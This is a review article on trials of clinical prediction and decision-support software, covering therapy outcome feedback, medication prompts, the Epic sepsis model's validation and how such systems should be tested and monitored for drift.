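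A later English trial, *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing the effect of a prediction alone. It studied internet therapy in an NHS service in Berkshire, with 51 therapists and 1,034 patients in the analysis. A neural network trained on data from 45,876 earlier patients predicted whether each patient would improve by a reliable amount. Half of the therapists saw this prediction on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Patients in both groups filled in the same questionnaires.

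Overall, the predictions made no difference to symptoms. In both groups the average PHQ-9 score fell from between 13 and 14 to between 9 and 10 over eight weeks. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, so it could have missed a benefit as small as the average in the meta-analyses, but probably not a much larger one.

Among patients whom the model expected not to improve, those whose therapists saw the prediction were about 5% more likely to improve reliably in depression. There was no such difference for anxiety. The team made subgroup comparisons like this for nine outcomes, including several measures of how much patients used the programme. Even if the predictions had no effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one apparent difference about 37% of the time. The depression result is therefore a reason to run another trial, but it is not good evidence of a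 benefit.

The setting may have limited what therapists could do. They mostly communicated through written messages of about 150 words every 10 to 14 days, and the tool predicted failure without suggesting what to change. Its first prediction was also negative for more than 60% of patients, so it did little to show therapists who needed attention.

The therapists liked the tool. About half said it led them to spend more time reviewing difficult cases, and their patients completed about 14 more activities on average. But the trial showed no clear effect on patients' health. The researchers worked for Amwell, which sells the therapy programme, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

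Adding advice doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In 2022 Lutz and colleagues reported a trial of the full Trier system with 538 therapist-patient pairs. The system gave therapists recommendations, warnings and what they call problem-solving tools, which included videos, exercises and worksheets. Access to the feedback had no overall effect on outcomes.

Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy did better by 0.2 standard deviations, but this doesn't show that the advice worked, because only access to the system was randomised. Feedback was also associated with better outcomes when therapists rated it as useful, but they may find it most useful with patients who are easy to help.

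### Changing the treatment after a warning

The trial with the largest effect required therapists to change the treatment. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2019), in *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, used the red and green spreadsheet to sort 251 patients in the fourth week of a nine-week online insomnia treatment. Half of the 102 red patients, chosen at random, got an adapted treatment, and the other half carried on as before.

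The therapist adapted the treatment by phoning the patient for about half an hour to find out what was getting in the way, and then offering more support by phone, printed materials in the post or extra reminders. Therapists were not allowed to add a new kind of therapy or start working on another problem, such as worry or a difficult relationship.

Symptoms fell by at least half in 24 of the 51 patients with adapted treatment (47%) and 13 of the 51 without it (25%). That is about 22 more successes per 100 red patients, although with groups this small the true figure could be from about 3 to 40. The odds of treatment failure were two thirds lower with adapted treatment. The groups' improvement differed by *d* = 0.59, far more than any effect in the meta-analyses.

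Adapting other treatments would probably help less, because insomnia treatment has a few well-defined tasks and the standard version involved so little contact that it was easy to add more. Full remission was not clearly more common with the adaptation, and the researchers didn't follow patients after treatment ended. But the patients did not know they had been classified or randomised, so their ratings of their own sleep are more trustworthy than patients' ratings in most of these trials.

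The researchers put the extra therapist time at 14 minutes a week, comparing the adapted group with everyone on standard treatment, including the green patients. Red patients on standard treatment got less time than green ones because they completed fewer parts of the programme and so gave their therapists less to reply to. The adapted group got about 87 more minutes in total than these red patients (roughly 180 instead of 93), or 17 more a week over the last five weeks. That is still a small amount of extra time, but it almost doubles the total, and some of the benefit may come from that alone.

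### The Karolinska trial

In all four of these trials, the therapists knew whether they had the new system or were giving the adapted treatment. Therapists with a new tool may work harder for a while, and those left out may lose interest. The Karolinska trial, with 401 patients, is meant to prevent this by hiding its real purpose.

Bjurner and colleagues let both groups of therapists think they were in the experimental group. The therapists without the tool received individual comments on their first messages to patients, to make the cover story about supervision believable. All therapists signed an agreement not to discuss their routines with outsiders or the other group. The patients and the staff who interviewed them afterwards also didn't know who was in which group, so the team calls the trial triple-blind. The supervisors did know, because the same people supervised both groups.

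The researchers randomised therapists in pairs with a similar capacity for patients, and randomised the patients separately. Each therapist treated patients in only one group. Most of the therapists were psychology students or trainees with little experience of internet therapy, partly because experienced therapists might have recognised the sham supervision as ordinary practice. But adapting a treatment takes more skill than following a manual, so experienced therapists might benefit more from the warnings.

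The main analysis covers only patients at risk, defined as those the software rated red at any point. The software also rates patients in the comparison group, without showing their therapists the result, so the team can compare patients with similar forecasts. Limiting the analysis to patients at risk makes it more sensitive than averaging over everyone, since about half of the patients should never be rated red.

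It could also create bias, because some green patients may turn red later if the tool leads their therapists to give them less help. They would then count as at risk in the group with the tool, while similar patients in the other group would not. The team plans to compare patients who were never at risk separately, which should help show whether the tool harmed anyone by reducing their support.

The trial may be too small. The team planned for an effect of 0.50, based partly on the insomnia trial. If the real effect is 0.36, the figure for support tools in the 2021 meta-analysis, a trial with about 200 at-risk patients would have only a 60 to 70% chance of detecting it, depending on how many drop out. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore not show that the tool is useless.

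No results from the trial appear to be public as of December 2026. Treatment ended in July 2024, and the team planned to start its analysis in February 2025. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT*, still lists the trial as active, with no results. Tundra Space's copy gives December 2025 as the completion date.

### Noticing, adapting and extra time

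A warning might help because the therapist notices a problem, because the treatment changes, or because the patient gets more of the therapist's time. Most trials change all three at once. A clinic that doesn't know which one helps could pay for prediction software when a few more phone calls would have worked as well.

Some evidence suggests that warnings change what therapists notice. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists estimated each patient's chance of improving at sessions one, five and ten. Therapists who saw scores without warnings stayed as optimistic as those who got no feedback. Therapists who also received warnings and support tools had become less optimistic by session ten. But patients did better in both feedback groups, so more realistic expectations can't be the whole explanation.

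Noticing that progress has stalled may not be enough. The same review cites recent studies in which warnings alone had no benefit, and suggests that they can demoralise therapists who get no guidance on what to do. Hisler and colleagues found less evidence of demoralisation. The therapists in their study were neutral on whether a bad forecast was demotivating, and mostly disagreed that it meant they could do nothing.

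In the insomnia trial, therapists knew that all 102 patients were classed as red, including those who stayed on standard treatment, so the difference in results between the two groups must come from the adaptation or the extra time. The trial can't show how much therapists would have done after a warning if they had been free to choose.

Testing the effect of extra time by itself requires a different kind of trial. *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* describes one in Finland, which randomised 101 patients to a weekly 15-minute call or to the usual written support, regardless of how they were doing. Its main outcome was whether patients continued the programme, and it also measured depression.

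| What the trial compares | What it can isolate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shown or hidden, with the same questionnaires in both groups | The warning, plus whatever the therapist then decides to do | Hisler and colleagues |
| Adapted or standard treatment, when therapists know that both groups are at risk | Adaptation and extra time together | The insomnia trial |
| Extra calls or none, whatever the patient's progress | Extra time | The Finnish trial |
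| Adapted treatment or the same number of extra minutes of ordinary support | Adaptation | None of the trials described here |

The Karolinska trial doesn't fit into any one row because its tool combines a warning with instructions to adapt the treatment and spend more time. The trial will show whether the combination works. The team is also logging the minutes spent on each patient, but this won't fully separate the effect of time, because therapists tend to give more time to patients who are doing badly (confounding by indication).

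One trial could separate all three by randomising at-risk patients to four groups: a hidden warning, a visible warning, a visible warning with additional ordinary support, and a visible warning with an adapted treatment that takes the same amount of time. But it would need about 390 at-risk patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between any two. If half of all patients are at risk, the trial would have to treat more than 3,000 people, nearly eight times as many as the Karolinska trial.

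## Do prompts to change medical treatment improve patients' health?

Prompts to change treatment sometimes improve patients' health, but trials show changes in prescribing far more often than changes in health. Most trials have been too small or too short to show whether patients feel better or live longer.

### Choosing an antidepressant

The trial closest to the case at the start of this article is AID-ME, which tested software from a Montreal company called Aifred Health. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues describe it in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025). Patients fill in the PHQ-9 every week, and the clinician's screen combines two kinds of advice:

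- **Guideline steps.** A decision tree based on Canadian depression guidelines suggests options and doses. It uses the patient's current treatment, the severity of the depression and how far the score has moved, and it updates at every visit.
- **Predicted remission.** A neural network trained on 9,042 patients from 21 earlier studies estimates the patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. The screen ranks these by their probability and also lists the guideline treatments that the network can't assess, such as psychotherapy.

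The network's predictions apply only to the first choice of drug, because it can't account for a treatment that has already failed. Once a patient stops improving, the advice comes from the guideline steps.

The trial randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States. The control group received the same questionnaire scores and training in the guidelines, so the trial tested whether the software adds any benefit when clinicians already have this information. Neither the patients nor the staff who rated their depression knew which group the patients were in. The clinicians did know, but the team didn't tell them which outcomes it was measuring.

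After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) were in remission with the software and none of 19 without it. Depression scores fell by an average of 12.0 points with the software and 4.9 without it, on a 0-to-60 interview scale. Patients with the software had fewer adverse events, such as drug side effects (an average of 1.9 per patient, against 2.7). All three serious adverse events were in the software group, though the investigators at those sites judged that the software hadn't caused any of them.

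The true difference in remission is probably smaller than the reported 29 percentage points. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the control patients, or two people, to recover. If two had, the remaining gap would have been small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in five. Their main test also treated patients as independent, although the trial had randomised clinicians. The team ran out of money before it could recruit more patients. Clinicians with the software enrolled 53 of the 74 patients, and may have been more enthusiastic about treating them too. Many of the researchers were employees or shareholders of Aifred.

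If the benefit is real, the predictions may not account for most of it. About two thirds of the clinicians looked at them at the first visit and, as intended, almost none did later. At the next three visits, 68 to 80% opened the guideline steps. The network also tended to rank the same drug, escitalopram, first. A checklist that reminded clinicians to raise the dose might have done nearly as well, but the trial had no group that used one.

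A larger trial tested PETRUSHKA, a web tool for choosing an antidepressant. The tool also ranks drugs with prediction models, but it asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid and adjusts the ranking to match, as *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains. A patient who most wants to avoid weight gain could therefore get a different recommendation from one who most wants to avoid drowsiness at work.

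The trial randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and its results were published in April 2026. By week eight, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. Adverse events led 9% of the PETRUSHKA group to stop, compared with 16% in usual care. At 24 weeks, the average score on the PHQ-9 depression scale was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it. The adjusted difference of 1.9 points corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.3, twice the average effect of progress feedback in psychotherapy.

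But only 258 of the 540 participants had a PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison could be badly biased. Patients and doctors also knew who had the tool, and patients who helped choose a drug may be more willing to put up with it. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, said in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation* that separating the effect of asking about preferences from the tool's other effects would take a much larger trial with a different design. His team is planning a double-blind one.

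### Blood pressure in kidney disease

High blood pressure and kidney damage make each other worse. Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, tested prompts for 2,026 patients with both problems at 15 primary care practices in the Boston area. The patients' average age was 75, and their average systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) was 154 mm Hg.

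The software made its recommendations easy to follow. If a patient was taking 5 mg of the blood pressure drug lisinopril, for example, the doctor saw an alert with an order for 10 mg already ticked, along with a blood test to check that the higher dose was safe. A doctor who didn't want to place the order had to give a reason. The team had also emailed these doctors to ask them to pledge to follow the recommendations. For doctors in the control group, the software identified the same kinds of patients but showed no alerts.

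After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.6 mm Hg with the alerts and by 11.7 without them. So about 80% of the fall would have happened anyway, partly because the trial selected people on a day when their reading was high. The remaining 2.9 mm Hg is too little for one patient to notice, although the team argues that reductions of more than 2 mm Hg across a population prevent some strokes and heart attacks. The share of patients below 140/90 was 50.4% with the alerts and 47.1% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

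The prescriptions don't seem to account for the whole benefit. At the visit that triggered the alert, 24.8% of patients in the alert group got an order for one of the recommended types of drug, compared with 10.0% in the control group. If the 15 extra patients in every 100 produced the entire difference, each of their prescriptions would have had to lower blood pressure by about 20 mm Hg, far more than one new drug or higher dose usually achieves. Doctors may have made other changes at later visits. Samal and colleagues also point out that the alert told doctors the patient had kidney disease, which alone could have changed their decisions.

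A larger Chinese trial had similar results. In the LIGHT trial (2024), Song, Wang and colleagues randomised 94 primary care practices with 12,137 hypertension patients. Software that proposed a drug regimen for each patient led to more prescribing in line with guidelines and a modest fall in blood pressure. Both trials had better results than earlier systems. Samal and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of decision support for many conditions, which found small improvements in prescribing and testing but none in patient outcomes. In that analysis, median systolic pressure was 1 mm Hg higher with the software.

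### Heart failure

In one common form of heart failure, the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. Guidelines recommend four classes of drug for it, and many patients take only some of them. The PROMPT-HF trial randomised 100 clinicians in one American health system. When those in the alert group opened the ordering screen, they saw which of the four classes the patient was taking, with "none" in bold red beside any that were missing.

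Thirty days later, 176 of 685 patients (25.7%) in the alert group were taking an additional class of heart failure drug, compared with 117 of 625 (18.7%) in usual care, according to I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022). The researchers said that clinicians would need to see alerts for only ten patients to produce one improvement, but that figure fits a broader outcome that also counts higher doses. For an additional class alone, the figure is about 14. AstraZeneca, which sells a drug in one of the four classes, paid for the trial, and three of its employees were among the authors. The clearest increase, though, was in beta-blockers, an older class mostly available as cheap generics.

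Clinicians accepted 25% of the recommendations and said they would deal with another 48% later. Their main reasons for refusing, any of which can be valid, were low blood pressure, failing kidneys, a drug the patient hadn't tolerated, and the patient's own refusal.

PROMPT-AHF used similar alerts for 1,012 patients hospitalized with acute heart failure, but AJMC's *Tailored EHR Alerts Fail to Improve Acute HF Medication Prescription at Discharge* reports that the alerts didn't increase prescribing. Doctors may be reluctant to add long-term drugs while a patient is still unstable, or may expect the patient's usual cardiologist to do it.

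### Opioid use disorder

A trial in 92 American primary care clinics tested Opioid Wizard, a tool that recommends treatment for people who are addicted to opioids or at high risk of an overdose. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) reports the results for 10,891 patients. Within 30 days, 14.0% of patients at clinics with the tool had an order for an addiction medicine or a referral to a specialist, compared with 9.4% at other clinics. Orders for naloxone, which reverses an overdose, rose from 0.7% to 1.4%.

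There was no detectable difference in overdoses or deaths between clinics with the tool and those without it. Patients also had medicine for about the same number of days over the next three months, with a median of 84 days at clinics with the tool and 83 at the others. The median almost certainly covers only patients who got a prescription, because most of the 10,891 patients had no order. If more people started treatment at clinics with the tool and each stayed on it for about as long as patients elsewhere, those clinics provided more treatment in total.

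It is uncertain whether the prompts to treat opioid use disorder (OUD) improved patients' health. I.M. Matters' *Clinical decision tool increased OUD treatment orders in primary care* notes that the researchers counted orders and referrals, not whether patients collected the medicine or saw the specialist. They also left out methadone, which other clinicians would have prescribed. There were about 40 extra naloxone orders among more than 5,000 patients, too few to have a visible effect on deaths.

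In a survey reported in *Primary care clinicians' perspectives on an electronic health record-integrated clinical decision support* (2026), clinicians at clinics with the tool became more confident about screening for addiction, diagnosing it and referring patients, but not about prescribing buprenorphine, the main addiction medicine that a family doctor can offer. Of the 55 who had used the tool at least once, 80% said it made their tasks easier, but only 44% were likely to recommend it to colleagues.

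### Kidney disease in Beijing

The clearest negative result is in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomised 30 primary care centres in Beijing, which had 3,390 patients with kidney disease. Kidney specialists trained the doctors at every centre, and half of the centres also got the software.

Over six months, the share of patients taking a type of blood pressure drug that protects the kidneys rose from 46.0% to 61.3% with the software and from 44.2% to 59.7% without it. The share with cholesterol under control rose from 56% to about 82% in both groups. Blood pressure and blood sugar control didn't clearly improve in either group.

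Zheng and colleagues think the training produced these gains and left little for the software to add. Use of the kidney-protecting drugs had been flat in the five years before the trial, which supports their explanation, but the trial had no group without training to confirm it. The cholesterol figures are also less reliable than they look, because only 63% of the patients who came back had a cholesterol result at six months.

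The software's design probably mattered as well. Warnings about unsafe drugs appeared automatically, but doctors had to click to see advice about starting a drug. They did so 735 times in six months, at centres with 1,912 patients in the trial. In interviews, doctors said they were reluctant to start drugs whose benefits nobody would notice for years and whose side effects might appear within weeks.

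The pop-up warnings may have worked better. Among patients with poor kidney function, 5.2% were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers (which can harm the kidneys) at centres with the software, compared with 8.3% at the others. Centres with the software also had lower use of the diabetes drug metformin among patients whose kidneys were too weak for it to be safe. These are simple comparisons between the groups, so differences in prescribing before the trial could explain some of the gap.

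The Beijing patients also had less room to improve than those in Boston. Their average systolic pressure at the start was 127 mm Hg, below the target of 130, so the trial provides little evidence about how well the software would work for patients whose treatment was clearly failing.

### Fewer vascular events after stroke

Decision support usually improves prescribing without showing a clear benefit in serious outcomes, and GOLDEN BRIDGE II is the main exception. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 patients admitted to 77 Chinese hospitals within a week of a stroke caused by a blocked artery. At 38 of the hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment, mostly to prevent another stroke.

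Within three months, 2.9% of patients at the hospitals using the software had a new stroke, had a heart attack or died from vascular disease, compared with 3.9% at the other hospitals. At 12 months the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. Serious bleeding, the main risk of drugs that prevent clots, was no more common with the software.

Neither disability nor deaths from all causes differed significantly, although a 2025 conference report, NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality*, had also announced fewer deaths. Most disability comes from the first stroke, so preventing a second event in one patient out of 100 would hardly change the total, though one physician who reviewed the paper found it odd that disability was unaffected.

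The improvement in care seems too small to explain how the software prevented so many vascular events. Patients at hospitals with the software received 91.4% of the recommended items of care, such as particular drugs and tests, compared with 89.8% at the other hospitals. With about 7.6 items per patient, that is 12 more items for every 100 patients, and there was one fewer vascular event per 100. If the extra care accounts for this difference, every 12 extra items prevented one event, and few preventive treatments work that well in three months.

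The software may have improved things that the checklist didn't measure, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. The hospitals with the software also trained their physicians, and everyone knew which hospitals had it. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' warning that differences in outpatient care might have affected the results. The trial is good evidence that the software and training together helped, but weaker evidence that the recommendations did.

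### Why better prescribing may not show up as better health

The table compares the trials. It lists staying on an antidepressant as a process outcome because taking a drug for longer isn't an improvement in health by itself.

| Trial | Advice | Process outcome | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-ME, depression | Ranked antidepressants and guideline steps | Clinicians opened the guideline steps at most visits | Remission in 28.6% with the software, 0% without |
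| PETRUSHKA, depression | Antidepressants ranked by predictions and patients' preferences | 17% stopped the drug by week eight, against 27% | PHQ-9 score 1.9 points lower at 24 weeks, with half the scores missing |
| Samal and colleagues, kidney disease and high blood pressure | A drug order ticked in advance | 24.8% got a recommended drug order, against 10.0% | Systolic pressure fell 2.9 mm Hg more |
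| PROMPT-HF, heart failure | Missing classes of drug | 25.7% started another class, against 18.7% | 30 days was too short to judge |
| Opioid Wizard, opioid use disorder | Addiction medicine, referral or naloxone | 14.0% had an order for medicine or referral, against 9.4% | No difference in overdoses or deaths |
| Zheng and colleagues, kidney disease | Pop-up safety warnings, and other advice on request | No difference in starting protective drugs | No difference in blood pressure, blood sugar or cholesterol control |
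| GOLDEN BRIDGE II, stroke | Cause of the stroke and preventive treatment | 91.4% of recommended care given, against 89.8% | New vascular events in 2.9%, against 3.9% |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that clinicians ignore much of the advice. This explanation fits the Beijing trial well, and ignored advice limits the benefit elsewhere too. Half of the Boston patients got none of the recommended actions at the visit that triggered the alert, even with orders ticked in advance and a pledge to follow them. More insistent prompts might help, but they would also add to alert fatigue, and some of the patients had good reasons not to change treatment.

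Changing a few patients' treatment also has only a small effect on the average for everyone:

average benefit = extra share of patients whose treatment changes × share who take it × benefit to those who take it

Suppose adding another class of drug cuts a heart failure patient's chance of dying within a year from 10% to 8%. PROMPT-HF's alerts led clinicians to prescribe another class to about seven more patients in every 100. If all seven took it, the whole group's death rate would fall from 10% to 9.86%. A trial would need about 1.4 million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. PROMPT-HF had 1,310, so finding no difference in deaths in a trial of its size is almost no evidence against the prompts.

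The benefit would be smaller still if patients didn't take the drug, but the trials provide little evidence on this. The Boston team and the opioid researchers counted orders, which don't show whether patients took what was ordered. In AID-ME, patients in both groups said they took about 95% of their doses, so the software didn't work by getting people to take their tablets. PETRUSHKA is the best evidence that persistence matters, since its patients stayed on their drugs longer and were less depressed later, though one may not have caused the other.

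Short follow-up is most limiting when a drug is meant to prevent harm years later. Stroke patients are at high risk of another stroke in the first few weeks, which helps to explain why GOLDEN BRIDGE II could find a difference by three months. The benefits of protecting a kidney take much longer to appear. Zheng and colleagues had planned to follow hospital admissions for three years, but after the six-month results they decided not to go ahead with the trial as designed.

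A trial can also miss a benefit if its control group improves, which may have happened in Beijing because of the training. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failures were too rare in both groups for a benefit to show clearly.

The value of a process outcome, such as the number of prescriptions, depends on what doctors already know about the treatment. Other trials have shown that the recommended heart failure drugs save lives, so an extra prescription for a suitable patient is worthwhile even if PROMPT-HF couldn't measure its effect on the patient's health. No comparable evidence shows that patients do better on the antidepressant a program ranks first, so a trial that only counted how often doctors followed AID-ME's ranking would provide almost no information about patients' health.

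Heart failure researchers still mostly measure prescribing. *A Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support* describes the plan for a trial of software that reads patients' records and points out missing drugs. The trial is meant to include more than 2,100 patients, and its main outcome is the change in their medication after 90 days.

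## How should a system be tested before and after it enters care?

Researchers can test a system in six stages, starting with old records, where a mistake harms nobody, and ending in routine care.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Whether predictions work for patients the model hasn't seen | Whether they work in later years or elsewhere | TRIPOD+AI |
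| Later patients and other sites | Whether predictions still work when patients and clinics differ | Whether the software works with live data | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent mode | Whether the software runs properly and predicts well in this clinic | How clinicians respond to it | TRIPOD+AI, for the predictions |
| Small supervised use | How clinicians use the advice, and what goes wrong | Whether patients do better | DECIDE-AI |
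| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit lasts as care and software change | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |
| Monitoring in routine care | Whether accuracy or patients' health is changing | Why it is changing | None of these four |

The reporting standards, such as TRIPOD+AI, are checklists of what researchers should disclose. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* points out that following them makes research more transparent but doesn't establish that its methods were sound or that the system works.

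In the first stage, developers train a model on some of their records and test it on the rest. A random split puts patients from the same years in both groups, which makes the test easy. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a Stockholm study, trained its models on the earliest 80% of patients and tested them on the most recent 356. It also kept the test patients out of every earlier step, such as choosing inputs, because information about them could otherwise leak into the model and inflate its score. But all the patients came from one clinic, so the test provides little evidence of how the models would perform at another.

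Old records are even less useful for testing recommendations than for testing predictions, because they don't show how patients would have done on a different treatment. Off-policy evaluation can only estimate this.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure at an outside hospital involved a model that warns of sepsis. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a patient who develops the condition higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own institution and got 0.63, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged 18% of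 hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from Epic defining the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. The Michigan team ignored any warning that came after the clinician had acted, because even a correct warning is useless by then.

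The Michigan result is consistent with other outside tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the team set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26%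 of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old.

The alert cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases still varied a lot between hospitals. It was a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients.

The 60% figure also doesn't cover all patients. The new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases.

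An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the critical studies had mostly tested first-generation models. That is true, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model, compared with 95 using the second. The new study also can't show how well the second model works without local adjustment, or whether it saves lives.

### Silent mode and first use

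A hospital can find many of these problems by running the software in silent mode before any clinician sees an alert. Staff can learn whether blood results reach the software in time, what it does when a questionnaire is missing, and how many alerts it would send on a busy day. They can also check whether the model is well calibrated, for example whether treatment fails in about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of failure.

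*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported accuracy figures, but far fewer checked the output against what was happening to the patients. For software that proposes treatments, that check may be the most useful part of a silent trial. If a clinician had compared the silent recommendations with the patient's full story in the opening example, they would have discovered the skipped tablets before the software advised anyone to raise a dose.

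Silent mode can't show how people react to advice, so in the next stage, a few trained clinicians use the system under close supervision. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software for Alzheimer's disease, suggests comparing clinicians with and without the system on how often they change a decision, how long they take, what extra tests they order and what serious errors they make. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) adds that a hospital should decide in advance how it would return to working without the software.

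This stage is too small to establish safety. If 100 patients go through it and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%.

### An outcome that matters to patients

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better, and only if it measures their health. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support published up to April 2022. In 57% of them, the main outcome was purely a process outcome. Of the 106 trials, 61% reported a positive result, but many of these results were changes in what clinicians did.

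Commercial products often have even less evidence behind them. By December 2025, American regulators had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of these devices read scans, and requiring evidence that every one saves lives would be unreasonable. Software that recommends changes to a patient's treatment affects health more directly, so the case for measuring that effect is stronger.

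A good main outcome is one that the patient would notice and that a change of treatment could affect before the trial ends. For depression, that might be symptoms at three months and whether the patient is back at work. The Karolinska trial's main outcome is the symptom scale for each patient's diagnosis, but Bjurner and colleagues are also measuring daily functioning, quality of life, adverse events and the need for further treatment, with a follow-up at 12 months. These extra measures are a useful check because the tool's predictions are about the same symptom scales used to judge the trial's success.

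### Why a successful system looks inaccurate

Once clinicians act on a system's warnings, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 74 would fail treatment if nothing changed. Their therapists adapt the treatment, which prevents 24 of those failures, leaving 50. The share of correct flags seems to have dropped from 74% to 50%, although the software made the same predictions.

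| What therapists do after the flag | Flagged patients who fail | Apparent share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 74 of 100 | 74% |
| Rescue 24 patients | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Rescue every patient who would have failed | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Give up on 10 patients who would have recovered | 84 of 100 | 84% |

Judged after launch by how accurately it predicts outcomes, a perfect system looks worthless and a harmful one looks better than it did before launch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and keep a good AUC, and that a falling AUC can be a sign of benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors prevent the fall with fluids and hydrocortisone, so the model appears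 to have overestimated the risk.

Acting on alerts can also inflate a system's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the patient more likely to be counted. The team doubts this had much effect, because recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts.

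A randomised comparison group solves the problem. The software rates every patient, but only a randomly chosen half of the therapists see the ratings. Among every 100 flagged patients whose therapists don't see the flag, treatment fails for 74, so 74% of flags are correct. When therapists do see the flag, treatment fails for 50 in every 100, so showing it prevents 24 failures. Bjurner and colleagues plan to measure their model's accuracy this way, using only the patients whose therapists worked without the tool. Those therapists may still notice some problems unaided, but this doesn't invalidate the measurement, because the model was trained on patients in ordinary care and predicts their outcomes under that care.

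The comparison group disappears when the trial ends and everyone gets the system. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) discusses indefinitely hiding the output for a few randomly chosen patients. If the system flags 500 patients a year at a clinic and the flag is hidden for 50 of them, the clinic can estimate the share of correct flags to within about 12 percentage points. But if flags prevent treatment failure in 24 of every 100 flagged patients, hiding 50 flags means about 12 extra failures a year. The paper raises this ethical objection, which is weaker while nobody knows whether flags help and grows stronger as the tool becomes part of standard care.

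### Drift

A model's accuracy can also undergo an actual decline, called drift, even if nobody changes the software. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every model eventually goes out of date because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change. If a therapy clinic starts to accept people who refer themselves, its new patients may be less severely ill than its earlier ones, and a model trained on the earlier patients will predict too many failures. Even a small change in routine, such as dropping the weekly chats in the Swedish adolescent trial, may cause drift.

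The share of correct flags could fall because the model has drifted or because clinicians acted on the flags and prevented treatment failures. Outcomes in patients whose flags were hidden from clinicians can be used to distinguish the two. If treatment still fails in 74% of these patients, the model is as accurate as before, but if it fails in only 50%, the model has drifted.

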